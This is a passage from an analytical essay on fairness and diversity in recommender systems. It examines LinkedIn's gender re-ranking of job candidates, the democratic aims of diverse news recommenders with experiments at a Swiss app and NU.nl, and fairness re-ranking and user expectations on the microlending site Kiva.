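A second version of the experiment, in which the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, provides clearer evidence. In the set where the majority had far more experience, the three women received 18.4% of the choices for moving help under the re-ranked order, while three men with the same records and positions received 23.3%. For shopping, the women received 25.8% and the men 18.5%. Employers' ideas about who suits which job thus weakened the effect of the list but did not cancel it.

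The participants also had their own fairness rules. In a sample of 100 longer written answers, about one in eight described trying to choose men and women equally. Some participants who had passed over one group for one job tried to make up for it in another.

The experiment probably tested a stronger intervention than LinkedIn's. The re-ranked lists printed in the paper put women second, fourth and sixth. LinkedIn's published algorithm, applied to the same scores, would have put them third, fifth and eighth. The participants also were not running a business, and they saw all ten candidates on one screen, whereas a real recruiter may never reach the later pages.

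### Who counts as qualified

The algorithm can work toward any gender mix, so the important decision is which mix to set as the target. Geyik and colleagues chose the mix among people who match the search, partly because it is easy to explain. A recruiter who looks up the gender mix of, say, sales associates in Anchorage will find the same mix in the search results. This target roughly corresponds to a standard called equal opportunity, under which a qualified person's chance of appearing near the top does not depend on gender. If the target were the mix among all members, the standard would be demographic parity, and the top results would have the same mix for every job.

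"Qualified" here means only that a profile fits the recruiter's filters. If men claim skills that equally able women leave out, a filter for those skills lets in more men, and the re-ranking then preserves the imbalance. Even an accurate pool may reflect past exclusion. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) give the example of a search that returns 80 men and 20 women. Equal treatment would leave women at 20% of the results. A principle of equity might justify showing more women if barriers or needlessly narrow requirements had kept women out, but this would mean treating candidates differently because of their gender.

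### The need for gender data

Every version of this ranking needs a gender for each candidate. The 2018 system counted candidates by inferred gender. A wrong inference puts a person in the wrong group, which can decide who appears at a place where a minimum applies. Geyik and colleagues recognised that if candidates were asked directly, they could gain places by giving a false answer.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues at LinkedIn later considered adding random errors to members' demographic data to protect their privacy. They accepted this for measuring bias but rejected it for correcting scores, because the company would knowingly give some members a wrong score. Wrongly inferred gender affects a candidate in much the same way, although nobody introduces that error on purpose.

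LinkedIn has less data on race. Only about 6% of its US members have reported theirs, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). LinkedIn therefore estimates the probabilities of members' races from their surnames and locations, encrypts these estimates, and deletes the individual records once it has calculated group averages. It uses the estimates to measure the fairness of its systems.

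### What LinkedIn told recruiters

LinkedIn announced the change. *LinkedIn launches gender diversity insights in products*, a 2018 article in the trade magazine Recruiter, reported that searches would "reflect the gender distribution of the underlying talent pool". A recruiter who read this knew the general rule, which is more than the shopper in the earlier example knew about the bonus. But the recruiter could not tell from it which candidates had moved in a particular search, or what the order would otherwise have been. Geyik and colleagues do not report whether the users in the live test knew about the re-ranking, or what they thought of it.

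LinkedIn's "diversity nudges", launched in 2022, were more visible to recruiters. They alerted recruiters when men or women made up less than 45% of the candidates, according to HR Brew's *Everything you need to know about LinkedIn's new DE&I recruiting tool* (2022). The alert gave the ratio of men to women and suggested other skills, locations or companies to add to the search (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*). Recruiters could choose whether to widen the pool in response to a nudge, whereas re-ranking automatically changes the order of candidates already in the pool.

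LinkedIn's statements about its other products can add to the confusion. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?* quotes LinkedIn's Sakshi Jain as saying that the company's systems do not use age, race or gender to determine the visibility of posts and profiles in the Feed, the stream of posts on members' home pages. The statement does not cover candidate search.

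### Later policy and an outside audit

By 2023 LinkedIn's default had become what Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues call equal AI treatment. For candidate rankings this requires predictive parity, meaning that people with the same score should do equally well in practice, whatever their group. In a LinkedIn product that suggests profiles to view, women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the system was underrating them. Engineers should first look for a correction that does not use demographic data, and use it only as a last resort.

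Predictive parity does not require representative ranking, since a list can satisfy it and still have very few women near the top. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues therefore moved representative ranking into a separate category, product equity, alongside the nudges, but did not announce its withdrawal.

Behzad and colleagues examined the lists between December 2024 and May 2025, without LinkedIn's permission. They ran 78 searches from New York in Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the tool, and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and these labels matched their own reading of 5,700 profiles 95% of the time. In nearly all the detailed job searches they analysed, women were under-represented in the first 25 places, but the gap had mostly disappeared by about the 75th to 100th place.

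In the 12 searches with the most complete data, average skew was significantly worse than LinkedIn's published −0.011 at the end of each of the first four pages. Some of this gap arises because a short list can't match every percentage exactly (three places can't be 40% female), but at the very top the gap remained after the researchers accounted for the best possible mix. When they repeated a search on later days, women also dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 more often than men, by about seven percentage points.

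Because the gap shrinks further down the rankings, Behzad and colleagues think LinkedIn probably still uses some form of gender re-ranking that works poorly at the top. That inference is shaky, because any ranking of a fixed pool must approach the pool's mix as it nears the end, and six of the eight searches they selected for near-complete results returned fewer than 200 people. The audit is stronger evidence that the 2018 figures did not hold for these searches than it is of what LinkedIn was running. The researchers also never saw a diversity nudge, but they had access only to the Lite version.

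LinkedIn's 2026 measurements use the newer standard. Osoba and colleagues tested an unnamed system that ranks members, comparing adjacent members in the list to see whether the lower-placed one did better. They found no significant evidence in the top six places that the system ranked Black, Hispanic and Native American members too low or too high. The test would give the same result for a list with hardly any of these members near the top, as long as the order of those who appeared was justified.

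## News recommenders that aim at a diversity of topics and viewpoints

LinkedIn re-ranked candidates to benefit the candidates. When a news site varies a reader's list to improve public debate, the change is meant to benefit society, including people who never visit the site. The reader may also enjoy the variety, but the argument for it does not depend on that.

Designing a news recommender for diversity depends on an idea of what public debate needs, and people disagree about that. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, starts from two tasks of the media in a democracy, informing citizens and providing a forum where different opinions meet. These tasks can conflict, because a recommender that gives each reader exactly the news she needs may inform her very well but leave her with little in common to discuss with anyone else. How serious that is depends on the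 theory of democracy, and Helberger works out what several theories would require.

### Four ideas of what diversity is for

In the liberal model, a citizen's main political duty is to vote, and otherwise people may read what they like. Consuming only cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable if the reader freely chose it, as long as the media warn the public in a crisis and cover elections properly. Diversity here means a wide choice, including a choice of how the recommender works. The recommender may give popular views more prominence, but it should not nudge anyone.

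Under the participatory model, citizens should take an active part in politics. The recommender should therefore draw their attention to what they ought to know, and represent the main political views in society proportionally. It may nudge someone who reads only sport towards some political news.

In the deliberative model, people form their opinions by weighing them against other people's. Opposing views should get equal space, however many supporters each has, and the tone should be calm. The recommender should also show readers arguments they have not seen before, which requires some information about their opinions.

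The critical model, which Helberger treats only briefly, gives priority to marginalised people and unpopular views. Its articles may be emotional and deliberately provocative.

Suppose that parliament has voted to raise the pension age on the day of a football final, with no election near. A reader who follows football and opposes the higher pension age might see these lists:

| Model | First | Second | Third |
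|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Match report | Interview with the winning coach | Pension vote |
| Participatory | Pension vote and how each party voted | How the pension system works | Match report |
| Deliberative | The case for a higher pension age | The case against it | Match report |
| Critical | Cleaners too worn out to work longer | Carers with no pension at all | Pension vote |

Only the liberal list resembles a purely personalised result. The models also differ on filter bubbles, in which readers see only what matches their existing views. Deliberative democrats see these as a serious problem. A liberal may see some of them as useful "expertise bubbles", and in the critical model they can give marginalised groups a place to find their voice. Helberger concludes there is no gold standard. She thinks the deliberative type would suit public broadcasters, and the critical type is unlikely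 to develop under normal market conditions.

### Turning the aims into numbers

Ordinary diversity metrics cannot distinguish these aims. An article on pensions and one on immigration may share little text and still take the same political side. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) therefore proposed five metrics for "normative diversity". *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt them in a single framework.

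Each metric measures the distance between the mix of articles in a list, Q, and a reference mix, P. For calibration, the reference is the reader's own history. For fragmentation, it is other readers' lists, so a high score means people see different news events. The remaining metrics compare the list with all the articles available at the time. They cover emotional tone, political viewpoints, and the share of people from minority groups. A high score is not necessarily good. A liberal recommender can have high fragmentation, while a participatory or deliberative one should keep it low.

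To allow for the drop in attention down a list, RADio weights each article by 1 divided by its position. In a list of four, the articles count for 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the total. Adding up the weights for each viewpoint gives Q. The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

distance = √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q))

M is the average of P and Q. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly mixed a distribution is, calculated as −Σ *x* log₂ *x* over the shares *x*. The result ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common.

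Suppose three-quarters of the day's articles on the pension vote support the higher age and a quarter oppose it. The table compares three possible lists of recommendations with three targets. A participatory editor might want the list to match the split in the day's articles, a deliberative editor might want an equal split, and a critical editor might want the day's split reversed.

| List, from the top | Weight of "for" | Distance from 75/25 | Distance from 50/50 | Distance from 25/75 |
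|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, for, for, against | 88% | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Against, for, for, for | 52% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Against, against, for, against | 16% | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

For the top left-hand distance, Q is 88/12 and M is 81.5/18.5. The formula gives 0.691 − 0.406 − 0.265, or about 0.02, and the square root is 0.14.

Each list is closest to a different target, although two of them contain the same mix of articles. Moving the one critical article from the bottom to the top makes a roughly proportional list almost perfectly balanced, because the top position counts for nearly as much as the other three combined. A reader who looks at all four articles may well disagree that three against one is balanced.

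The published viewpoint metric always measures distance from the available articles, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues look for a high distance when the recommender has a critical aim. This can mislead, because a list of four articles in favour of the higher pension age would score 0.37, which is fairly high for a list with no dissent. It is safer to state the desired mix, as *D-RDW* (2025) does by scoring recommenders against chosen target values.

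RADio's labels are a bigger weakness than its formula. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested it on reading logs from MSN News, their software counted a person as a minority voice if it could not link them to a Wikipedia page. They call this largely oversimplified, and had no correct labels to check the software against. The formula also treats the difference between two left-wing parties as equal to the difference between the far left and the far right. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) builds on the same framework but uses media frames, the angles from which articles present an issue.

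### Five weeks with a Swiss news app

Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022) built a news app for German-speaking Switzerland to study how a politically diverse list of articles affects readers (*Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*). The app combined articles from six outlets, ranging from the left-wing weekly WOZ to the right-wing Weltwoche, and hid which outlet each article came from.

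Participants answered more than 20 political questions, which placed them on a left–right and a liberal–conservative scale. The app then gave each article the average position of the people who read it for more than ten seconds, with extra weight for those who liked it. This avoided judging the text, but an article's position may reflect its readers more than its content.

One group received articles close to their own position. Another received articles from the whole political spectrum, with slightly more from the centre, a mix the researchers based on Helberger's participatory model. A control group saw the newest articles first. After five weeks, the researchers surveyed the 151 of 265 recruits who had used the app enough, nearly all for at least three hours. Of these, 88 were in the control group, 35 had received narrow lists and 28 had received diverse ones.

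The lists changed what people read. The average distance between a reader's political position and that of the articles they read was 0.21 with narrow lists, 0.35 with chronological ones and 0.43 with diverse ones. But the readers did not notice the difference, and the groups gave similar answers when asked whether the app covered a broad range of news, included several political opinions or fitted their own views. People in the film and recipe studies also often failed to notice computed variety, but one might expect them to be more alert to it in politics.

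Satisfaction also did not fall measurably. The groups used the app about equally and found it equally easy and pleasant to use. They rated the news as similarly useful for purposes such as understanding society and making wise decisions, with an overall average of 3.71 out of 5. However, the groups were so small that a moderate drop could have gone undetected.

The main change in attitudes was in tolerance, which the survey measured by agreement with a single statement about being able to relate to opposing political opinions. Heitz and colleagues report higher tolerance with diverse lists, especially among conservatives. Their regression puts political position on a scale from 0 for conservative to 1 for liberal. Compared with chronological lists, diverse lists were associated with tolerance 1.44 points higher at the conservative end, about 0.16 points higher at the midpoint and 1.12 points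 lower at the liberal end. Hardly anyone was at either extreme, so the estimates for the two ends are extrapolations, but the results don't support a general claim that diverse news made readers more tolerant.

Readers with diverse lists also tended to want more news that contradicted their views, though this fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). Both they and readers with narrow lists had more faith than the control group in journalism's ability to solve society's problems, so diversity can't explain the difference. Political knowledge and participation did not differ between the groups. Readers reported all these attitudes only at the end, so the survey could not measure how much any individual had changed.

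### Larger experiments

Two newer experiments suggest that any effects on attitudes are small. *It ain't easy* (2025) varied how activating the language of the news was and how many alternative voices it included, in a single session with 715 people. It found very small effects at best on policy support, tolerance and political participation after controlling for people's backgrounds and existing attitudes. Extreme diversification also appeared to lower satisfaction. However, a single session is a weak test of effects that might build up over months.

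In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test around the 2024 US presidential election. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. A browser extension altered their feeds for up to six months. Participants had agreed to take part but did not know which version of the extension they had. One of the five altered feeds added news on topics that matched the user's interests, drawn from 95 credible outlets with different political leanings. Others moved constructive posts up or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties.

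Taken together, the five feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This is a small effect for an individual, but the researchers compare it with the gap's average growth of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. The added news also significantly reduced polarisation when analysed separately.

Across all five feeds, users reported slightly worse experiences. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers found no change in news knowledge, which the added news was meant to increase, or in empathy with political opponents. The benefit therefore seems real, but narrower than the ideal in Helberger's deliberative model.

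### Rules from newsrooms

Some newspapers have tried to build their editors' judgement into their recommenders. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) lists what the Dutch financial daily Het Financieele Dagblad wanted from its recommender, including surprise, timely news and more diverse reading. On Blendle, a Dutch site that collects articles from many publications, researchers gave some readers recommendations with more varied viewpoints, while others got lists the site had optimised only for relevance. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) reports that, among more than 2,000 users, the two groups behaved similarly.

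The Dutch news site NU.nl has published its diversity rules and their effect on clicks. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) describes the site's homepage, where editors fill positions 1 to 8 of the main list and a recommender fills positions 9 to 13. Two of the three researchers work for the site's owner, DPG Media.

NU.nl's editors worried that the personalised positions would confine readers to a few topics. The first remedy was to take the best article from each topic in turn. If a reader's predicted favourites are, in order, ten sports articles, three on politics, two more on sports and one on the economy, a list of six becomes sports, politics, economy, sports, politics, sports. The alternative was to take the ten most relevant articles and repeatedly delete the one whose text was most like the others, until five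 were left. One version compared texts using BERT, a language model, and another used TF-IDF, a method based on word counts.

For two weeks in January 2025, NU.nl randomly assigned its users to one of these methods or to the ordinary recommender.

| Method | Click-through rate | Average text similarity | Most common number of topics in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversification | 11.61% | 0.17 | 2 |
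| Topics in turn | 10.74% | 0.16 | 5 |
| Deleting similar texts (BERT) | 11.91% | 0.11 | 3 |
| Deleting similar texts (TF-IDF) | 11.62% | 0.13 | 2 |

Using BERT to remove similar texts increased clicks slightly. Choosing articles from each topic in turn reduced clicks, because the site had only six topics and the list therefore included some that the reader had little interest in.

In a later survey on the app's personalised page, readers rated the BERT lists as more relevant than undiversified ones (3.69 against 3.38 out of 5), but not more varied (3.48 against 3.67, not a significant difference). Only about 1.5% of those asked responded. Everyone received the BERT lists in one week and the undiversified lists in the next, so differences in the news itself may have affected the answers.

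As at BookCrossing, the successful method seems to have worked by removing near-duplicates, which serves readers well by any standard. The drop in clicks when the site took topics in turn is a better indication of what is lost when an editorial goal overrides readers' interests. Neither method accounted for political viewpoints, so a reader could get articles on five different topics, all from the same political side.

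### Whether editors may steer readers who asked for relevance

NU.nl ran its survey on a page called the "For you page". The name gives a reader good reason to think that the page's order reflects her interests. If editors use the page to broaden her political outlook, they are steering her without her agreement. Helberger connects this objection with the liberal tradition, which has long accused the media of patronising their audience. In that tradition, a preselected list is suspect if readers cannot find out why they got it or change its settings.

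Defenders of diversity goals reply that editors have always selected the news for readers, since no newspaper has room for everything. Ranking stories by clicks also steers readers, towards whatever attracts clicks. Recommenders now do part of an editor's work, so it seems reasonable to expect the organisations that run them to take on some of an editor's responsibilities.

This reply is less convincing as a defence of hidden steering. A printed front page is the same for everybody, so readers can see what the editors chose, compare it with a rival paper and complain. A personalised list is different for each reader, and only the publisher can see them all. A print editor also did not know what each reader had read last week. A deliberative recommender needs that kind of information to find arguments that will challenge her, so the civic goal requires a political profile of each reader, which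 seriously intrudes on privacy.

Helberger thinks transparency matters most for this type of recommender, because readers may otherwise assume that they are getting a full overview of the debate. Participants in the Swiss study did not know that an algorithm was selecting their news, and Heitz and colleagues suggest that this may have prevented a backlash against opposing views, though they did not test the idea. If they are right, telling readers how their news is selected could undo some of the benefit, so publishers might be reluctant to do it.

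Those who defend steering readers toward more diverse news need an experiment in which readers are told about the diversity rule and their attitudes still improve. They also need to justify the mix of topics and viewpoints they aim for, since the same list can be balanced by one standard and lopsided by another. Finally, they need to explain why a front page shared by all readers can't provide that diversity.

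Critics need to show that readers mind, or lose something they value. The Swiss readers found diverse lists just as useful, but people can't object to a rule they don't know about. Critics who would rather give readers control must also address the worry that people will use it to shut out other views. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) offers them some support. Among readers of an ordinary news recommender, two of three subgroups saw significantly less diverse news over time. The researchers suspect that extra controls helped other readers keep more variety, although overall the news viewed with and without those controls did not differ noticeably in diversity.

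One possible compromise is NU.nl's homepage, where editors choose the top eight articles for everyone and the recommender fills only the next five. Helberger also mentions leaving diversity to the front page and using recommendations for further reading. Readers would still get news they had not asked for, and if the site labelled the two parts clearly, they would know which articles the editors had chosen.

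## Kiva's microloans and what users expect of a fair recommender

Whether people object to a hidden goal depends partly on what they expect a recommender to do. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder explored those expectations in interviews published in 2021, using the lending website Kiva as their main example. Kiva is a US nonprofit through which people lend small sums, most often $25. By early 2026 it had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries, according to *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026).

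On Kiva, the lender is the user and the borrower is the provider, whose "item" is a loan request. A request usually stays on the site for 30 days or until lenders have funded it in full. The order in which lenders see requests therefore affects who gets funded, but often indirectly. *The Many Faces of Fairness* (Smith, Buhayh and colleagues, 2023) explains that Kiva works through local lending organisations outside the United States, and that most borrowers on the site already have their money from one of them. If lenders pass over a request, the local organisation has less money to lend to its next borrowers.

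*Mitigating Bias in Online Microfinance Platforms* (2020) estimates that lenders took four days longer to fund retail businesses than other kinds, and six days less to fund the arts, after controlling for loan features and economic conditions where the borrower lived.

### A bonus for regions missing from the list

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Fairness-aware Re-ranking for Microlending*, proposed a recommender that would give different groups of borrowers a fair chance of appearing. Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, had described an earlier version and tested it on Kiva's records, grouping borrowers by world region. Kiva did not yet have its own recommender.

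The algorithm takes the list from an ordinary recommender and builds a new one, loan by loan. For each place, it picks the loan with the highest score:

score = relevance + λ × τ × bonus

A loan gets the bonus only if the new list does not yet include its region. By default the bonus is the same for every region (one-eighth, if there are eight), though a designer can raise it for some. The algorithm does not need data on which regions are under-represented. Popular regions get onto the list anyway, so the bonus mostly helps less popular ones.

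The factor τ is the lender's tolerance for variety. It is the entropy of her past loans across regions, so it is higher the more evenly she has spread them. With base-2 logarithms, τ is 0 if she has lent in only one region, 1 if she has divided her loans equally between two, and 3 if she has divided them equally among eight. The 2019 version works the same way, except that it divides a fixed total weight between relevance and the bonus, as in the shop example.

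Suppose the ordinary recommender gives a loan in Kenya a relevance of 0.80, one in Uganda 0.78, one in the Philippines 0.74 and one in Samoa 0.66. To isolate the effect of τ, assume these scores are the same for three lenders. The designer sets λ at 0.4, and the site has room for three loans.

| Lender's past loans | τ | Added to a new region | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one region | 0 | 0 | Kenya | Uganda | Philippines |
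| Equally in two | 1 | 0.05 | Kenya | Philippines | Uganda |
| Equally in eight | 3 | 0.15 | Kenya | Philippines | Samoa |

Once the Kenyan loan is on the list, the Ugandan loan no longer gets a bonus, because the list already includes a loan from Africa. For the second lender, losing the bonus is just enough to put the Philippine loan ahead of the Ugandan one. For the third lender, the Philippine and Samoan loans both rank above it.

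This partly fixes a fault in the BookCrossing algorithm, which added the same amount of variety to every reader's list. But it also leaves the list in its original order for a lender who has only lent in Africa, although habits like hers may be one reason other regions get less. People who already lend widely see most of the changes. Past loans are also an uncertain guide to tolerance, since a lender may have stuck to one region because she never came across the others. New lenders have no past loans, a problem Liu and Burke left for later work.

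### What wider coverage costs in accuracy

Liu and Burke had eight months of Kiva's records, covering 178,788 lenders and 113,738 loans. Ordinary collaborative filtering works badly on such data because a loan disappears from the site once lenders have funded it. A $200 loan can have at most eight lenders, while a popular film can collect thousands of ratings. The researchers therefore grouped loans that matched in country, purpose, sector, size band and the borrower's gender, and treated each group as one item. They kept only the groups with at least ten lenders and the lenders who had funded loans in at least ten groups.

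Without re-ranking, the average list covered 34% of the eight regions. Asia supplied 25% of the items but received 38% of the recommendations, while Oceania supplied 2% and received 0.2%. When Liu and Burke let accuracy fall by 5%, coverage rose to almost 70%. Coverage was nearly the same whether the algorithm adjusted the bonus to each lender or gave every lender the same one, so the adjustment did borrowers very little harm.

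A 5% loss of accuracy seems small compared with doubling the number of regions covered. Liu and Burke suggest that it may not be a real loss, because people's ratings are too inconsistent for small differences in accuracy to mean much. However, a region counts as covered if just one of its loans appears, even at the bottom of the list. No lender saw the new lists, so the test could not show whether anyone would have funded the added loans. The 9,999 lenders who remained in the data were fewer than 6% of the total, and all had funded at least ten kinds of loan, so they may have been unusually open to variety.

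Later studies extended the method to more than one kind of disadvantage. In *Opportunistic Multi-aspect Fairness through Personalized Re-ranking*, Sonboli, Eskandanian and colleagues (2020) use each person's tolerance on several dimensions at once and report a better trade-off than earlier methods. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023) applied two fairness goals to Kiva data, one for loan size and one for the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. Lenders who were open to variety in one respect were mostly open to it in the other, so the same people would see most of the changes made for either goal.

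### A separate row on the live site

By 2021 Kiva's website showed loans in themed rows, such as loans recommended for the lender, loans to groups of borrowers, and loans that were almost fully funded. Most loans reached their target within four days. The rest tended to lose lenders' attention until just before the deadline. *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* (Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kiva tried to help loans during this middle period.

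Kiva added a new row called "Spotlighted by Kiva" without changing the order within the existing rows. To fill the new row, the researchers trained 30 models, one for each day of a loan's time on the site, to predict which loans would fail to reach their target that day. Every day the system drew 100 loans at random, weighted towards those most likely to fail, and displayed the 20 at highest risk.

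In a 20-day test, some visitors saw this row in second place, below their personal recommendations. Others saw the row of group loans, previously the second most successful on the site, in that position. Logged-in visitors added loans to their baskets from the new row 38% more often than from the group row, and anonymous visitors did so 126% more often. Activity in the other nine rows did not change significantly. Kiva made the new row permanent.

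Burke and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy may partly be an artefact of testing on old records. Their result is encouraging but narrower than that conclusion. The new row did better than the group row but did not beat the personal recommendations, and groups of borrowers lost their row in the test. The researchers measured whether users added loans to their baskets, and do not report whether lenders funded the spotlighted loans sooner. They also expected Kiva's charitable mission to make its users receptive.

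The reasons for adding a row instead of re-ranking the existing ones are just as relevant to users' expectations. Lenders could ignore spotlighted loans that did not interest them. Those who had learnt what the other rows were for would still find what they expected there, whereas adding a fairness rule to those rows might have put them off.

### What Kiva's staff mean by fairness

Smith, Buhayh and colleagues interviewed 23 Kiva employees from nine teams, in five countries, and found four ideas of fairness among them.

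Some employees judged fairness by consequences and wanted the site to favour loans that would most improve borrowers' lives, or loans that borrowers were likely to repay. Others wanted equal opportunity, which meant directing money to people and places with little access to it. A third idea was that lenders' own judgements of who deserved a loan should count. Some lenders enjoy making that choice, while others dislike choosing between two people who both need help. The last idea was that Kiva had duties to the people it served, although employees disagreed about what these were.

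Kiva's own research suggested that many of the loans that help most are also risky, because they go to people in a precarious position. More lenders may lose money if the site favours these loans, but it may neglect the people Kiva exists to help if it favours safe ones. One employee thought this conflict was exaggerated, since a lender who gets her $25 back can lend it again. If every loan had a 96.4% chance of full repayment, Kiva's overall repayment rate, and she always lent the money again, the same $25 would fund about 28 loans on average. At 90% it would fund ten, so a lender who always chose these riskier loans would do more good only if each one helped almost three times as much.

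Equal opportunity can also conflict with what lenders want. One employee had heard lenders say they would not fund a beauty salon because it did not seem important. Loans in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia filled more slowly than loans in Africa. Many lenders preferred women, who have received about 80% of Kiva's loans, and employees noted that men on the site were less likely to get funded. Worldwide, though, women have more trouble than men getting finance. A fairness rule meant to correct worldwide inequality would therefore favour women, while one meant to correct inequality on Kiva would favour men. LinkedIn's target similarly depended on which pool of candidates it used.

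A site that pushes its lenders too hard may lose them. One employee said Kiva had found limits to how far it could push them. Another worried that lenders who were steered towards risky loans and then lost money might feel "betrayed or misled".

Several employees wondered whether Kiva should intervene at all, and one compared intervening to "playing God". Another argued that Kiva was responsible for the result whether or not it intervened, because it already decided which loans reached the site and built the algorithm that ordered them. This employee rejected the view that Kiva was just a marketplace where some loans succeed and others do not.

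The disagreement continued after Kiva began recommending loans in search results and emails as well as in rows. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues held workshops with nine employees between December 2024 and June 2025. One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another feared that personalisation would trap lenders in an "echo chamber" of familiar countries and sectors. A third proposed asking lenders on arrival whether they wanted to choose loans themselves or have Kiva choose for them. Participants in all three workshops agreed on a few things to measure, but they could not predict how improving one would affect the others.

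Both studies rely on employees' impressions of what lenders want. Neither reports interviews with lenders or borrowers, and each has a Kiva employee among its authors.

### What thirty students thought recommenders did

Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied users' views in *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*. They interviewed 30 students at a large US state university, 18 women and 12 men aged 18 to 32. Half studied computing or a related subject. All had used recommenders such as Amazon's or Netflix's, and each received $10.

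The interviews began with the students' experiences of recommenders and their "folk theories", the informal explanations people develop for how a technology behaves. Even a wrong folk theory can affect what people do. Someone who thinks that a single click will fill her feed with similar videos, for example, may avoid clicking on anything she is only curious about. Sonboli and colleagues wanted to find the gaps in these theories so that designers could address them.

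The students understood the basic mechanism of recommenders fairly well, especially how much data platforms collected about them. Some described something close to collaborative filtering. One explained that if many people who bought a hammock also bought a sleeping bag, the system might recommend one to the next hammock buyer. Others found recommenders opaque.

The students knew much less about provider fairness. When the interviewers asked how recommendations could be unfair, very few said they had considered providers, the people whose items the system recommends. After a short discussion of how a recommender affects providers, many said that fairness to them was important. One student who had not thought much about sellers before said that small sellers on Amazon and new musicians on Spotify were probably at a disadvantage to those who were already big. Most students still did not know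 how a fairness goal might change their own recommendations.

In the second half of the interviews, the interviewers described Kiva and asked how it should explain a fairness-aware recommender. Most students wanted an organisation to state its fairness goals, whether in a brief note or on a full page. One suggested the "about us" section. Another preferred that the organisation build the goals into particular features, like Spotify's "New Music Fridays", rather than apply them across the whole platform, so that users would still feel they had a choice.

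The students disagreed about how much to explain, and where. Several liked the idea of one general explanation for all the recommendations, with more detail available on request. Many wanted to know why lenders neglected a particular region and what good a loan there might do. When each loan had its own explanation, the wording and layout mattered a great deal, and one student asked for short, simple sentences that anybody could understand. There was little earlier research on general explanations. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) points out that most work on explanations concerns individual recommendations rather than how a system behaves overall.

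Some students were uneasy about fairness-aware recommendation. One called it manipulative "in some sort of way" and wanted the site to say briefly that it had changed the personalised ranking, then show the whole list without drawing attention to any particular loan. Several others wanted to know when a fairness goal was affecting their recommendations so that they could choose between fairness and personalisation. They pointed out that people disagree about what is fair, so a platform that pushes users towards the "fair" choice imposes its own definition.

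### Three features of an explanation

Sonboli and colleagues concluded that an explanation should do three things:

- **Define the goal.** It should say what the system means by fairness, for instance by describing how the recommendations affect providers.
- **Avoid pushing.** It should not pressure users into a decision, even a fair one, and should leave them free to prefer personalisation.
- **Disclose the motive.** It should say why the organisation adopted the goal, such as a problem it had found or a value it holds.

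On Kiva, such an explanation might read: "This list gives extra places to regions that would otherwise rarely appear. We do this because we want borrowers everywhere to have a similar chance of a loan. You can switch to a list based only on your past lending." Each sentence covers one of the features, though in a different order.

The switch in the last sentence is a feature that somebody has to build in addition to writing the explanation. Loans near the top get more attention whatever the note beside them says, so without a switch to another list, a lender who reads the explanation knows she is being steered but is still steered.

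Disclosing the motive for a recommendation can also put pressure on users. The students wanted to hear how a loan to a neglected region could help, but on a charitable site that information is itself an appeal. Burke and colleagues quote the text above Kiva's row of almost completed loans, where Kiva explains the row's purpose but also urges lenders to "be the difference maker". Designers could describe the problem without asking lenders to help, although many lenders might not see much difference.

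The three features summarise what the students asked for. The interviews did not test whether an explanation with these features would improve understanding or trust. Later experiments tried a short message with film recommendations, and fairness labels and controls with music recommendations.

### How common the expectation is

The paper begins by saying that users often expect purely personalised recommendations, and argues that they should therefore be told about fairness goals. But it does not measure how many users have that expectation. Its closest finding is that very few of the students had thought about provider fairness, but a person can be unaware of fairness goals and still assume that a shop promotes whatever earns it the most money. The student who spoke of musicians being "in favor of the algorithm" seems to have suspected that something besides listeners' tastes affected the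 recommendations.

The sample can't settle the question either. The researchers recruited whoever was available through social media, a notice board and classes, and say that their findings do not generalise to a wider population. They report most results as "many" or "several" students, without counts. Computing students were heavily over-represented and might be better informed than most users. If so, my guess is that ignorance of provider fairness could be even more common among other users.

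The students' interest in fairness is harder to interpret than their ignorance of it. An interviewer had just told them about the problem face to face, and few people would then say they did not care about poor borrowers. Sonboli and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to agree with an interviewer and want to appear decent, and that they might care less about fairness in a food delivery service. They recommend anonymous questionnaires or experiments that observe what people do. The students could also approve of fairness in an interview without having to accept a less suitable recommendation.

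Later literature sometimes overstates the result. In their study of Kiva's staff, Smith, Buhayh and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as evidence that "lenders" reacted well to a fairness explanation in a pop-up note. But that paper describes its interviewees as students who had used recommenders, and does not say that any of them had lent money on Kiva.

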